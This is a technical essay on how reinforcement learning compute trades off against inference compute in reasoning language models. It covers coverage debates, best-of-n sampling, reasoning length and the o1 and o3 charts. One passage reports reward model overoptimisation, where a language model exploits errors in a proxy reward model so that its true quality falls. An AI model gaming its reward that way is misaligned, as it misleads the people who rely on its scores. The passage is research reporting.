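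One objection is that a high pass@k can come from lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers. They found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that the untrained model solved less than 5% of the time. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, which counts only problems that a model solves in at least a chosen fraction τ of its attempts. This measure ranks RL methods differently from both pass@1 and pass@k at large k.

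Another objection is that the RL runs were too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reply by Liu and colleagues, who trained for longer in their *ProRL* experiments and reported that the model reached parts of the solution space it had not reached before. Yue and colleagues had themselves left open whether a model trained with more RL would eventually overtake the base model.

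Yao and colleagues offer an explanation for both results. In their analysis, the expected update to a token is proportional to its current probability. A promising token with a probability of 0.001 will appear in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts, so early training mostly strengthens successful tokens that were already common. As the probabilities of those tokens approach 1, their updates shrink. If the rare token then appears and earns a higher reward, training can shift probability towards it. Coverage would first fall and later grow. However, the theory models only one token at a time, and a run that has nearly eliminated the rare token may have to continue for a very long time before the token appears.

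*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the model had not solved in 256 samples became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable as training continued. Total coverage can therefore fall even when RL has taught the model to solve new problems. Restricting the updates to problems with no successes in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

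The clearest case of RL expanding what a model can solve comes from a task where the base model had almost no success to reinforce. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes training an image-reading model to find routes through mazes. RL extended the length it could handle from two steps to about six, with little success on much longer routes. On mazes needing five or more steps, the base model's success rate stayed at zero up to 512 samples, so no tested number of samples could replace the training.

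### Measuring the trade on the same models

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by Cheng and colleagues, gives the figures needed to express this dispute as an exchange rate. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. They also trained a second version of the Qwen model with 5,000 programming problems added to the mathematics set. Then they drew 1,024 samples per test problem from each model.

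The table shows Qwen before and after RL on mathematics alone. The last column, interpolated from the published pass@k values, gives how many samples the model needs before RL to match one sample after RL.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 | Untrained samples per trained sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | about 5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | about 4 |
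| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | about 5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | about 2 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% | about 4 |

One trained sample matches a similar number of untrained samples on AIME 2024 and BoxNet, but as the number of samples grows, the benefit of RL shrinks on AIME 2024 and increases on BoxNet. On AIME 2024, 16 trained samples match about 75 untrained ones, while 1,024 match only about 530. On BoxNet, a task of planning how to move boxes to their targets, 16 trained samples match about 170 untrained ones and 64 match about 980.

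These multipliers compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they don't give ρ, which requires comparing two different amounts of RL. The slope for RL compute can be taken from the fits that Cheng and colleagues made to their training runs. On AIME 2024, ten times more RL compute added about 13 points of pass@1 in the mathematics run. Going from one sample to four added 21 points to the trained model's score, or about 34 points per tenfold increase in samples. Dividing 13 by 34 gives a ρ of about 0.4, so ten times more RL compute raises the score about as much as going from one sample to two or three. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for the run that included programming, and a little over 0.4 for both runs on AIME 2025.

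These rates are close to Ord's 0.5 for o1, but they are based on only 30 questions per test, a perfect verifier and runs of only 200 steps. They also count all samples equally, although rollouts grew longer during training, so the saving in compute is smaller than the saving in samples. The rates hold only for the first few samples. Where more RL lowers pass@1024, ρ is negative at that budget, and a developer who trains for longer needs more samples to keep the same score and may not be able to reach it at all.

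The AIME changes at 1,024 samples are statistically weak. Coverage on the 2024 test fell because of two questions, one of which the untrained model had answered correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. The rise on the 2025 test also came from two questions. Some changes on the other benchmarks are far too large to be chance. Qwen solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts before training on mathematics and code, but in none afterward, because every program it wrote was too slow. Gemma went from 0 to 749 successes on one BoxNet problem.

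### RL as a change in the choice of strategy

To explain why coverage can move either way, Cheng and colleagues split a model's answer into two steps. The model first selects a strategy z for problem x, then carries it out to produce an answer y:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

In one mathematical model, for a given problem, RL favours the strategies that worked on the largest number of similar training problems. In the limit of long training with almost no penalty for moving away from the base model, the other strategies disappear and the surviving ones keep their original proportions relative to each other.

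Suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and training eliminates A, which raises the probabilities of B and C to 0.83 and 0.17. If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 5% to 17% on a new problem that only C can solve, and falls from 70% to zero on one that only A can solve. Coverage can therefore grow or fall, depending on how many problems of each kind the test contains, even though training added no new strategy.

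Cheng and colleagues looked for such changes in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each version. They used another language model to group answers by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. On one programming problem, the untrained model split its attempts among three methods, while the trained model used a binary search every time.

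About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that training produced new strategies, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. The reweighting account fits these results and explains why RL can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. It is harder to apply to the mazes, where there was nothing to reweight in 512 samples.

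### Best-of-n sampling and learned reward models

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) updates the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Best-of-n sampling instead leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

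OpenAI's WebGPT project (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, compared reinforcement learning (RL) with best-of-n sampling, where a reward model picks the best of n answers. Both methods used the same reward model. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the starting model to a single answer from it 68% of the time, and they preferred the RL-trained model's answer to that single answer 58% of the time. The RL training was therefore equivalent to drawing fewer than 64 samples. Combining RL with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone.

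How far does best-of-n move a model from its original behaviour? Rank all the answers a model might give by reward, and let u be the share that score below a particular answer. Without ties, choosing the best of n makes that answer nu^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this ratio, taken over the answers that best-of-n selects, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model:

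$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base model, usually estimated as log n − (n − 1)/n, is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.2 nats for n = 64. Ten times more samples adds about 2.3 nats, so the compute best-of-n needs grows exponentially with the divergence. RL doesn't have this limit, because the optimiser can keep changing the model's parameters.

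Moving further isn't always an advantage when the verifier is fallible. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement, and smaller ones trained on its labels as targets for optimisation. As optimisation continued, the large model's score first rose and then fell, because the language model was exploiting errors in the smaller one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the true score as

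$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. RL used much more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal performance or equal compute. An exchange rate measured on the reward model's own score could also keep improving after the answers had started to get worse.

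A developer can train a model to imitate best-of-n directly. BoNBoN, which *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) discusses, fine-tunes a model so that one sample approximates the best of n. A perfect imitation would match the quality of best-of-n with 1/n of the inference compute. The model would have to make its best answers up to n times more probable, and it would learn any errors the reward model makes in ranking answers.

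### Replacing pretraining with samples

The estimates so far concern RL. Villalobos and Atkinson instead estimated how far repeated sampling can replace the compute used to train larger models, mostly from published results for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. When a program can easily check every attempt, they estimate that using six orders of magnitude more inference compute can save three orders of magnitude of training compute. When checking is hard and only ten attempts can be submitted, they estimate a maximum saving of one order of magnitude of training compute, which requires about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute.

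In the common unit, these are ρ = 2 and ρ = 1.45. When answers are easy to check, the average rate is less favourable, but the trade can continue for much longer.

Villalobos and Atkinson expressed low confidence in the larger estimate, which they extrapolated over about twice the range they had fitted. One reason for doubt was that pass@k for Minerva, Google's mathematics model, levelled off as samples increased. If AlphaCode's pass@k also levels off at larger sample counts, the curve behind the estimate of six orders of magnitude for three is wrong.

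Both values are well above the 0.4 to 0.7 found for RL on AIME, so samples seem to replace RL more easily than pretraining. That would make sense if RL mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, while a larger pretrained model can produce solutions that a small one almost never does. But part of the difference must arise because the AIME rates cover only the first few samples, where each one adds most, while the AlphaCode estimates average over a much longer range.

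### Training for a known number of samples

Ordinary RL rewards a model for the average quality of one answer. If users will draw N answers and check them all, this is the wrong target. Ousherovitch and Tewari instead take the derivative of pass@N with respect to p, which gives the value of a small improvement on each problem:

$$w = N(1-p)^{N-1}$$

They multiply the usual GRPO weights by w. With N = 16, a problem the model solves half the time gets a weight of 0.0005, because 16 attempts will almost certainly solve it. A problem it solves 1% of the time gets 13.8. This shifts training toward problems where another success is likely to change the result. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly recommends concentrating probability on easy problems but preserving variety on those at the edge of the model's ability.

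Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the idea on Mistral-7B, an open language model, using a standard set of competition mathematics problems. With supervised training on correct answers, a version optimized for 64 samples scored 13.5% with one sample and 67.6% with 64, while the ordinarily trained version scored 15.8% and 59.8%. The optimized version roughly matched the ordinary version's 64-sample score with only 32 samples, so it needed about half the inference compute to reach that score, with almost no extra training compute.

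Their RL result was smaller. Training for 16 samples raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%, but each figure has a standard error of around two points, so the gain could be due to chance. For majority voting, which returns the most common answer, they weighted problems by how close the correct answer was to winning the vote. One version raised the 16-vote score from 19.2% to 23.0% and lowered the single-sample score by only 0.2 points.

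For best-of-N, the weight is N·F^(N − 1), where F is the share of answers that score below the current one. The same ratio determines the KL divergence of best-of-N. In a protein design test, a model trained this way for N = 4 had an average reward of 5.8 with one sample, compared with 7.3 for ordinary RL. With four samples it did better than ordinary RL, 9.1 against 8.0. Developers therefore need to predict how many samples users will draw, and a wrong guess can produce a worse model than ordinary RL would. The weighted updates are also noisier, which can offset the benefit at large N.

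Another approach is to train a second model to make the samples more varied. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests up to ten ideas for solving a mathematics problem. A 32-billion-parameter model, which they left unchanged, then spread its attempts across those ideas. The smaller model's reward depended on whether those attempts succeeded.

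Labiad and colleagues tested the pair on 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed in all of 128 attempts. With repeated sampling alone, the larger model solved 19.0% of them in another 128 attempts, so a fixed number of failures doesn't prove that a problem is unsolvable. With the suggestions, it solved 39.2% in the same number of attempts. The trained suggestions also helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was not involved in the training.

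## Training against longer reasoning

A longer chain of thought uses inference compute within a single attempt, where the model can check a step or abandon a method that isn't working. RL raises accuracy at a given length, so a user can reach the same score with fewer tokens. It also extends the length over which more tokens still help, which gives the user a reason to use more.

### Two changes to one curve

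Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. Its score rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens, up to 2,000 tokens, after which the model repeats itself and the score stays flat. RL then adds 6 points at every length up to 2,000 tokens and raises the limit to 30,000.

| Reasoning tokens | Before RL | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34% | 40% | 6 points |
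| 1,000 | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 46% | 52% | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 46% | 66% | 20 points |
| 30,000 | 46% | 76% | 30 points |

The trained model scores 46% with 1,000 tokens, while the untrained model needs 2,000 to reach the same score. In that range RL and reasoning length are substitutes, and training halves the inference compute needed. The untrained model can't score above 46% with any number of tokens, so longer reasoning can't replace training beyond that point. RL and length are complements there, and training adds 6 points with a limit of 1,000 tokens but 30 points with a limit of 30,000.

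The log-linear formula for performance can include this effect. Write L for the reasoning length and L* for the longest length at which more tokens still help:

$$P = a\log_{10}T + b\log_{10}\min(L, L^*) + c$$

Suppose each tenfold increase in RL compute $T$ multiplies $L^*$ by $10^{\gamma}$. A user who keeps $L$ fixed below the limit gains $a$ points and can trade them for tokens at the usual rate, $\rho = a/b$. If the user instead always lets the model reason up to the limit, they gain $a + b\gamma$ points but use $10^{\gamma}$ times as many tokens.

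When responses lengthen during training, the slope of the training curve is a + bγ. Dividing that slope by b gives ρ + γ, which overstates how much inference compute the training can replace. Longer rollouts may have inflated the AIME rates in the previous section this way.

### Ord's decomposition of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord measured both effects for two Anthropic models. The reasoning model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with various limits on its thinking or with "extended thinking" switched off. Ord used the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model. This pairing is an assumption he took from Epoch AI. It rests mainly on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of its predecessor.

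Ord plotted benchmark scores against output tokens on a logarithmic axis and drew a straight line through the reasoning model's points. The base model fell a little below that line. The vertical gap between the base model and the line is the gain from RL at fixed length, and the rise along the line from the base model's token count to the longest chains is the gain from longer reasoning.

He did this for three benchmarks: MATH level 5 (school competition problems), GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for the AIME competition).

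| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning | Token saving at equal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | about 2 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | at least 4 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | about 1.3 times |

The last column is calculated from Ord's lines. On MATH level 5, reasoning chains up to 30 times as long added 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so a 6-point gain matches the effect of using about twice as many tokens. The GPQA figure uses his remark that the longer chains took more than ten times the compute. The OTIS figure assumes the same 30-fold range as MATH level 5.

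On MATH level 5, RL cut the tokens needed to reach the old score by about 0.3 orders of magnitude and raised the number of tokens worth using by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Neither number is an exchange rate, because the comparison doesn't include the amount of RL compute. Ord's separate estimate from the o1 charts compares different amounts of RL.

A straight line fits the OTIS Mock AIME results poorly because the base model scored close to zero, where any realistic curve has to flatten. Ord says that the gain at fixed length stays well below the gain from longer reasoning whichever S-curve one fits. He also points out that if Anthropic improved the base model before RL began, some of the fixed-length gain came from that improvement, so RL's share is even smaller.

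I would use the word "share" more carefully, because when two inputs are complements, the credit each receives depends on which one changes first. In the invented example above, going from the untrained model at 1,000 tokens to the trained model at 30,000 adds about 36 points. Adding RL first and length second, as Ord does, credits RL with 6 points and length with 30. Adding length first swaps these figures. Ord had one data point for the base model, so he could not try the reverse order on Claude.

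Ord's order suits the question of cost, because a user who won't pay for longer chains gets only the fixed-length gain. But the rest of the gain may not have been available without RL. Ord's conclusion allows for this, since he attributes most of the benefit to the inference scaling that RL enables.

### Why Epoch's split is more even

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg used the same pair of Claude models and attributed about half the improvement to training. They measured improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older model's pretraining compute would have to grow to match the newer model's score. They fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for a family of models, then read off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.

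The total gain for Claude was around 10 times, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. Ho and Berg then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off to measure the gain from training alone. They divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it and found a roughly even split between training and longer reasoning.

With extended thinking off, the model still reasons in its visible answer, which Ord says is about twice as long as the base model's. Epoch AI puts the ratio at two to three, with extended thinking adding a further factor of 10 to 20. It lists the longer visible answers among the reasons to doubt its own split between training and longer reasoning, because some of the gain it attributes to training comes from longer reasoning.

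By Ord's slope on MATH level 5, using two to three times the tokens would add about 6 to 9 points. If the no-thinking mode lies on his line, it scores 12 to 15 points above the base model, or 35–45% of the total gain of 34 points. That share is close to Epoch's half, but at least half of those 12 to 15 points come from the extra tokens. A visible token takes as much compute as a hidden one, so Ord's way of counting is the right one for an exchange rate. Even if both counted tokens this way, the two splits would not match exactly, because Ord measures gains in percentage points and Epoch measures them in multiples of pretraining compute.

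Two models from one company can't show what happens as RL training increases. Ord says it would be more important to measure how ten times more RL moves the line of score plotted against tokens. He expects the line to shift up or left, and notes that results on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark suggest its slope usually stays the same. Comparing successive public models can't settle this, because each includes improvements unrelated to RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also says there is little data on RL scaling, and adds that the cost of a given capability falls fast.

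Another objection is to the forecast Ord draws from his figures that progress will keep making AI more expensive to use. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* would count a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. By that definition, an AI system that uses ten times the tokens on a job that takes a person ten times as long has not become more expensive relative to a human. The objection does not affect the decomposition itself, since both Claude models answered the same questions. But rising token use across the industry is weaker evidence for Ord's forecast if the tasks are also getting larger.

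### Why reasoning gets longer during RL

The best-known case of reasoning growing longer during training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a pretrained model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its average response length rose steadily during training as its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning as the model began to go back over earlier steps.

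Longer responses became more common because they were correct more often, although the reward did not depend on length. Suppose 16 rollouts for one problem include 8 short ones, of which 2 are correct, and 8 long ones that recheck their work, of which 4 are correct. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so GRPO gives the long rollouts an average weight of about +0.26 and the short ones about −0.26. The update therefore makes long responses more likely in the next batch.

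Some lengthening can also come from how the update is calculated. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, explain that the original form of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then receives a tenth as much correction per token as one of 1,000 tokens, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers.

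A limit on response length holds the process back. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a limit of 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. Accuracy and length both jumped when the limit rose. Fitting a single line across that change would overstate the gain from training, because part of it came from allowing the model more inference compute.

Longer responses increase the compute each training step uses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per step, which is about half a million tokens if they average 1,000 each and about five million if they average 10,000. If the average rose linearly from 1,000 to 10,000 during a run, the second half of the steps would use 70% of the tokens. Doubling the steps from the halfway point to the end would then multiply the compute by 3.4. Over that range, a performance curve plotted on a logarithmic horizontal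 axis would be about 1.8 times as steep against steps as against compute.

The real increase is larger, because the compute needed to compare tokens with one another grows with the square of the length, as Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *InftyThink+*. They add that models become worse at using information from the middle of a long text, and that a reasoning chain that reaches the model's maximum length ends without an answer.

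### Length without better reasoning

Rewarding length directly doesn't produce the same improvement. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's result in a small image-reading model that had already learned to follow instructions. Under ordinary RL, its responses became much shorter early in training, even though accuracy improved. Adding a reward for longer responses made them substantially longer but left benchmark accuracy about the same.

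Training with RL for correct answers doesn't guarantee that a long chain of reasoning will be useful either. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models trained this way on competition mathematics at different reasoning depths. Extra reasoning did not consistently help, particularly on hard problems that needed many separate attempts within the chain. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote sometimes did better. In those cases, the model gained less from extra tokens than it would have from repeated sampling.

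Measuring the value of longer reasoning in a fixed model requires a way to control the reasoning's length. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing for this purpose. To shorten the reasoning, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends it, followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, the experimenter blocks that marker and adds "Wait", so that the model continues reasoning. The slope of accuracy against length under this procedure estimates b with training held constant.

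After supervised training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions, Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened its reasoning by blocking the marker that ends it. This raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, or two more questions out of 30. The gain was 3 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 points on MATH500, where the model already scored 92.6%. The AIME score had levelled off by the time they had blocked the marker six times, and blocking it too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

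The supervised training had a larger effect. It raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50% and took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Extending the useful length of a chain can apparently take very little compute when good long chains already exist to imitate. These chains came from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models, and the 26 minutes don't include the compute used to train Gemini.

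### Penalising length

A developer can also use RL to shorten reasoning, by reducing the reward for long responses. There is clearly something to cut, since Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, still reasons excessively on some simple questions. One method that Nohara and colleagues tested, called ALP, gives a response y to problem x the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[y\text{ is correct}] - \beta \cdot \text{length}(y) \cdot \max\left(\text{acc}(x), \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

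where acc(x) is the share of the G rollouts that solved the problem and β sets the strength of the penalty. With 16 rollouts, a token costs 15 times as much on a problem that 15 of them solved as on a problem that one of them solved. The model therefore has a strong incentive to be brief on easy problems and a weak one on hard problems.

Nohara and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with several kinds of penalty at different strengths, keeping the number of training steps the same within each comparison. In many cases accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, which scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per problem with the best penalty, compared with 19.5% using over 12,000 tokens without a penalty.

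That penalty nearly halved inference compute and raised accuracy, and it must have reduced training compute too, since the rollouts were shorter. But a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well or slightly better with no penalty, and the best penalty strength differed between models and methods. Longer training might also move the peak.

A longer chain can make a model less accurate by making its answers less consistent. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that, as length grew, the most common answer kept improving but individual samples scattered more widely around it. Suppose a short-reasoning model's most common answer is right on 50% of problems and accounts for 90% of its samples, while a long-reasoning model's is right on 60% of problems but accounts for only 70% of its samples. Leaving aside correct answers outside the most common group, the short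 model scores 45% on one attempt and the long model 42%. Under majority voting with many samples, they score 50% and 60%, so the best length depends on how many samples the user will draw.

In a much larger system, the effect of a penalty changed during training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL that maximises correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer. It then began to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression. After that, its solutions lengthened again as its performance rose further. More RL therefore reduced inference compute during one part of the run and increased it during the others, so a single ρ for the whole run would hide these changes.

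Meta also reports results from using more inference compute by having several agents reason in parallel. They outperformed a single agent that thought for longer, with similar latency. These results can't be combined with the RL curves to calculate ρ, because Meta measures RL in training steps and compares the agents by latency. Several agents can use several times the compute of one agent with the same latency.

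Yan and colleagues attack the cost of long chains from another side. Their model reasons in rounds, writes a summary at the end of each, and starts the next round with only the question and the latest summary. Splitting 30,000 tokens into five rounds of 6,000 cuts the comparisons between tokens to about a fifth, before counting the summaries. RL then trains the model to decide when to summarise and what to keep. A correct solution that takes n rounds out of a maximum of φ earns

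$$R = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{\varphi}\right)^2$$

and a wrong one earns nothing, so the model gains nothing by stopping early with a bad answer. If the maximum is five rounds, a correct answer is worth 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method answered AIME 2025 questions with 32.8% less delay than ordinary long reasoning, and RL training ran 18.2% faster. Yan and colleagues also report higher accuracy than ordinary RL on AIME 2024, so the saving did not come from giving up performance.

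### Replacing steps in a diffusion model

Ordinary language models run the network once for every token, so RL can reduce the number of runs only by making the text shorter. A diffusion language model instead starts with a response that is all blanks and fills in several at each step, in any order. The user can change the number of steps without changing the length of the text. Using fewer steps takes less compute, but the model must then fill in more tokens at once, which usually makes the result worse.

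Zhan (2026), in *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models*, used RL to train LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, with responses fixed at 384 tokens, the trained model matched the baseline models with a quarter of the steps. With only 32 steps, filling in 12 tokens at a time, it scored 59.7%, about eight times the score of the original LLaDA. All the RL training used 128 steps, so the improvement extended to a much faster setting than the one used in training.

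Here RL training substitutes for inference compute but barely complements it, because the fixed length prevents longer reasoning. The RL run replaced 0.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute. However, the training covered a narrow kind of problem, so a developer who wanted the same saving on other tasks might need a new run for each.

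## The o1 curves and what they imply about the rate

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two charts, one of accuracy against RL compute and the other of accuracy against inference compute. Ord gets his exchange rate by comparing their slopes. The charts omit much of the information needed for this comparison, so his rate depends heavily on later data from o3 and GPT-5.

### What the charts show

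OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against training compute in the left chart and test-time compute in the right. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. OpenAI adds only that performance improves consistently with more RL and with more time spent thinking.

Ord judged by eye that each horizontal axis covers almost exactly two orders of magnitude. In the November 2025 version of the essay, Ord confirmed this using another OpenAI version of the charts, which has relative numbers on the compute axes. The absolute amounts of compute remain unknown.

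It is also unclear how long each version of o1 could reason when OpenAI tested it for the training chart. Ord reads that chart as ending at about 66% and the inference chart at about 80%, while OpenAI's results table lists the finished o1 at 74%. The two charts may therefore show different versions of o1, or the same version at different settings.

### From two slopes to one rate

On the inference chart, Ord reads a rise from about 20% to about 80% over 100 times more compute. That is 60 points over two orders of magnitude, so b, the gain from ten times more inference, is 30 points. On the training chart, 100 times more RL compute takes accuracy from about 33% to about 66%, so a, the gain from ten times more RL, is 16.5 points. The exchange rate is then

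$$\rho = \frac{a}{b} = \frac{16.5}{30} = 0.55$$

Ord rounds this to one half, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, and 10,000 times more RL compute matches 100 times more inference compute. Without the rounding, RL would need 3.6 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 4,000 times more, to go from 20% to 80%.

Small errors in reading the charts have a large effect on this multiple. If each of the four accuracies could be wrong by 3 points, ρ could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.72. Matching the effect of 100 times as much inference compute would then take between about 600 and 80,000 times as much RL compute.

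o1's inference slope looks normal for a reasoning model. Ord finds nearly the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on practice AIME papers, and a similar one for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. He adds that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly. So o1's low ρ probably doesn't come from an unusually large gain from longer reasoning compared with other language models, though these comparisons don't test the RL slope.

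The rate would be very different if the extra inference compute went into repeated sampling. OpenAI reports that o1 scored 74% on AIME with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. These gains are only 5 or 6 points per tenfold increase in samples. If RL still added 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute, ρ would be around 3. Part of the difference arises because a model that starts at 74% has less room to improve.

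Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave out methods such as best-of-n, and that including them might make the returns to inference even better. For o1 on AIME, sampling raised the highest score the model could reach, but each tenfold increase in compute improved the score much less through sampling than through longer reasoning.

### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

Ord's first check uses a chart from the launch video of o3, the successor to o1. The chart plots accuracy on another version of AIME against training compute, covering three orders of magnitude for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 percentage points per order of magnitude, close to the 16.5 from the original chart.

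Epoch AI concluded in an earlier analysis that the horizontal axis of the o3 chart most likely shows RL compute. If it showed total training compute, the earliest version of o1 would have scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's total, which is unlikely on such a difficult test. The presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the chart, and Epoch AI notes that outsiders don't know how OpenAI measures this compute.

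This check is only partly independent. The first three orders of magnitude come from training o1 and may include the same runs as the original chart, so only the last order is certainly new. The o3 chart also has no inference curve, so it supports Ord's value for a but provides no evidence about b.

Comparing o1 and o3 at equal performance tests the rate more directly, without using either of the two slopes. Ord uses an OpenAI chart of both models' scores against tokens, on which o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. Since o3 had about ten times as much RL compute, ρ is log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48.

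The main weakness of this comparison is that o3 may differ from o1 in more than the amount of RL. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's Nat McAleese attributed o3's better performance to the larger scale of its RL. If better data or algorithms also contributed, RL compute alone replaced less than two thirds of the tokens, and ρ is below 0.48. The token counts also measure the reduction in compute only if both models use about the same compute per token.

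The Decoder also reports that OpenAI increased compute by an order of magnitude both for RL and for o3's thinking. Ord's comparison takes the number of tokens into account, so the extra thinking doesn't distort it as it would a comparison of the models' best scores.

Ord's last check can't confirm the rate, because he has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He finds that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. He says this would fit the rate if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3.

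OpenAI says that GPT-5 outperforms o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, a two- to fivefold reduction. If GPT-5 had ten times as much RL, ρ would be between 0.3 and 0.7. With three times as much, it would be between 0.6 and 1.5, and with 100 times as much, between 0.15 and 0.35.

OpenAI's work on programming contests provides a comparison that Ord doesn't use. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 that had further RL on coding and competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 of 600 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from 1,024 samples.

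More RL therefore gave a better result with about a tenth of the samples. If o3 had at most ten times the RL compute of o1-ioi, ρ would be at least 1 when measured in samples. But if each o3 sample was ten times as long, o3 saved no inference compute. This version of o3 also had more recent training data, so the comparison is too rough to overturn Ord's rate.

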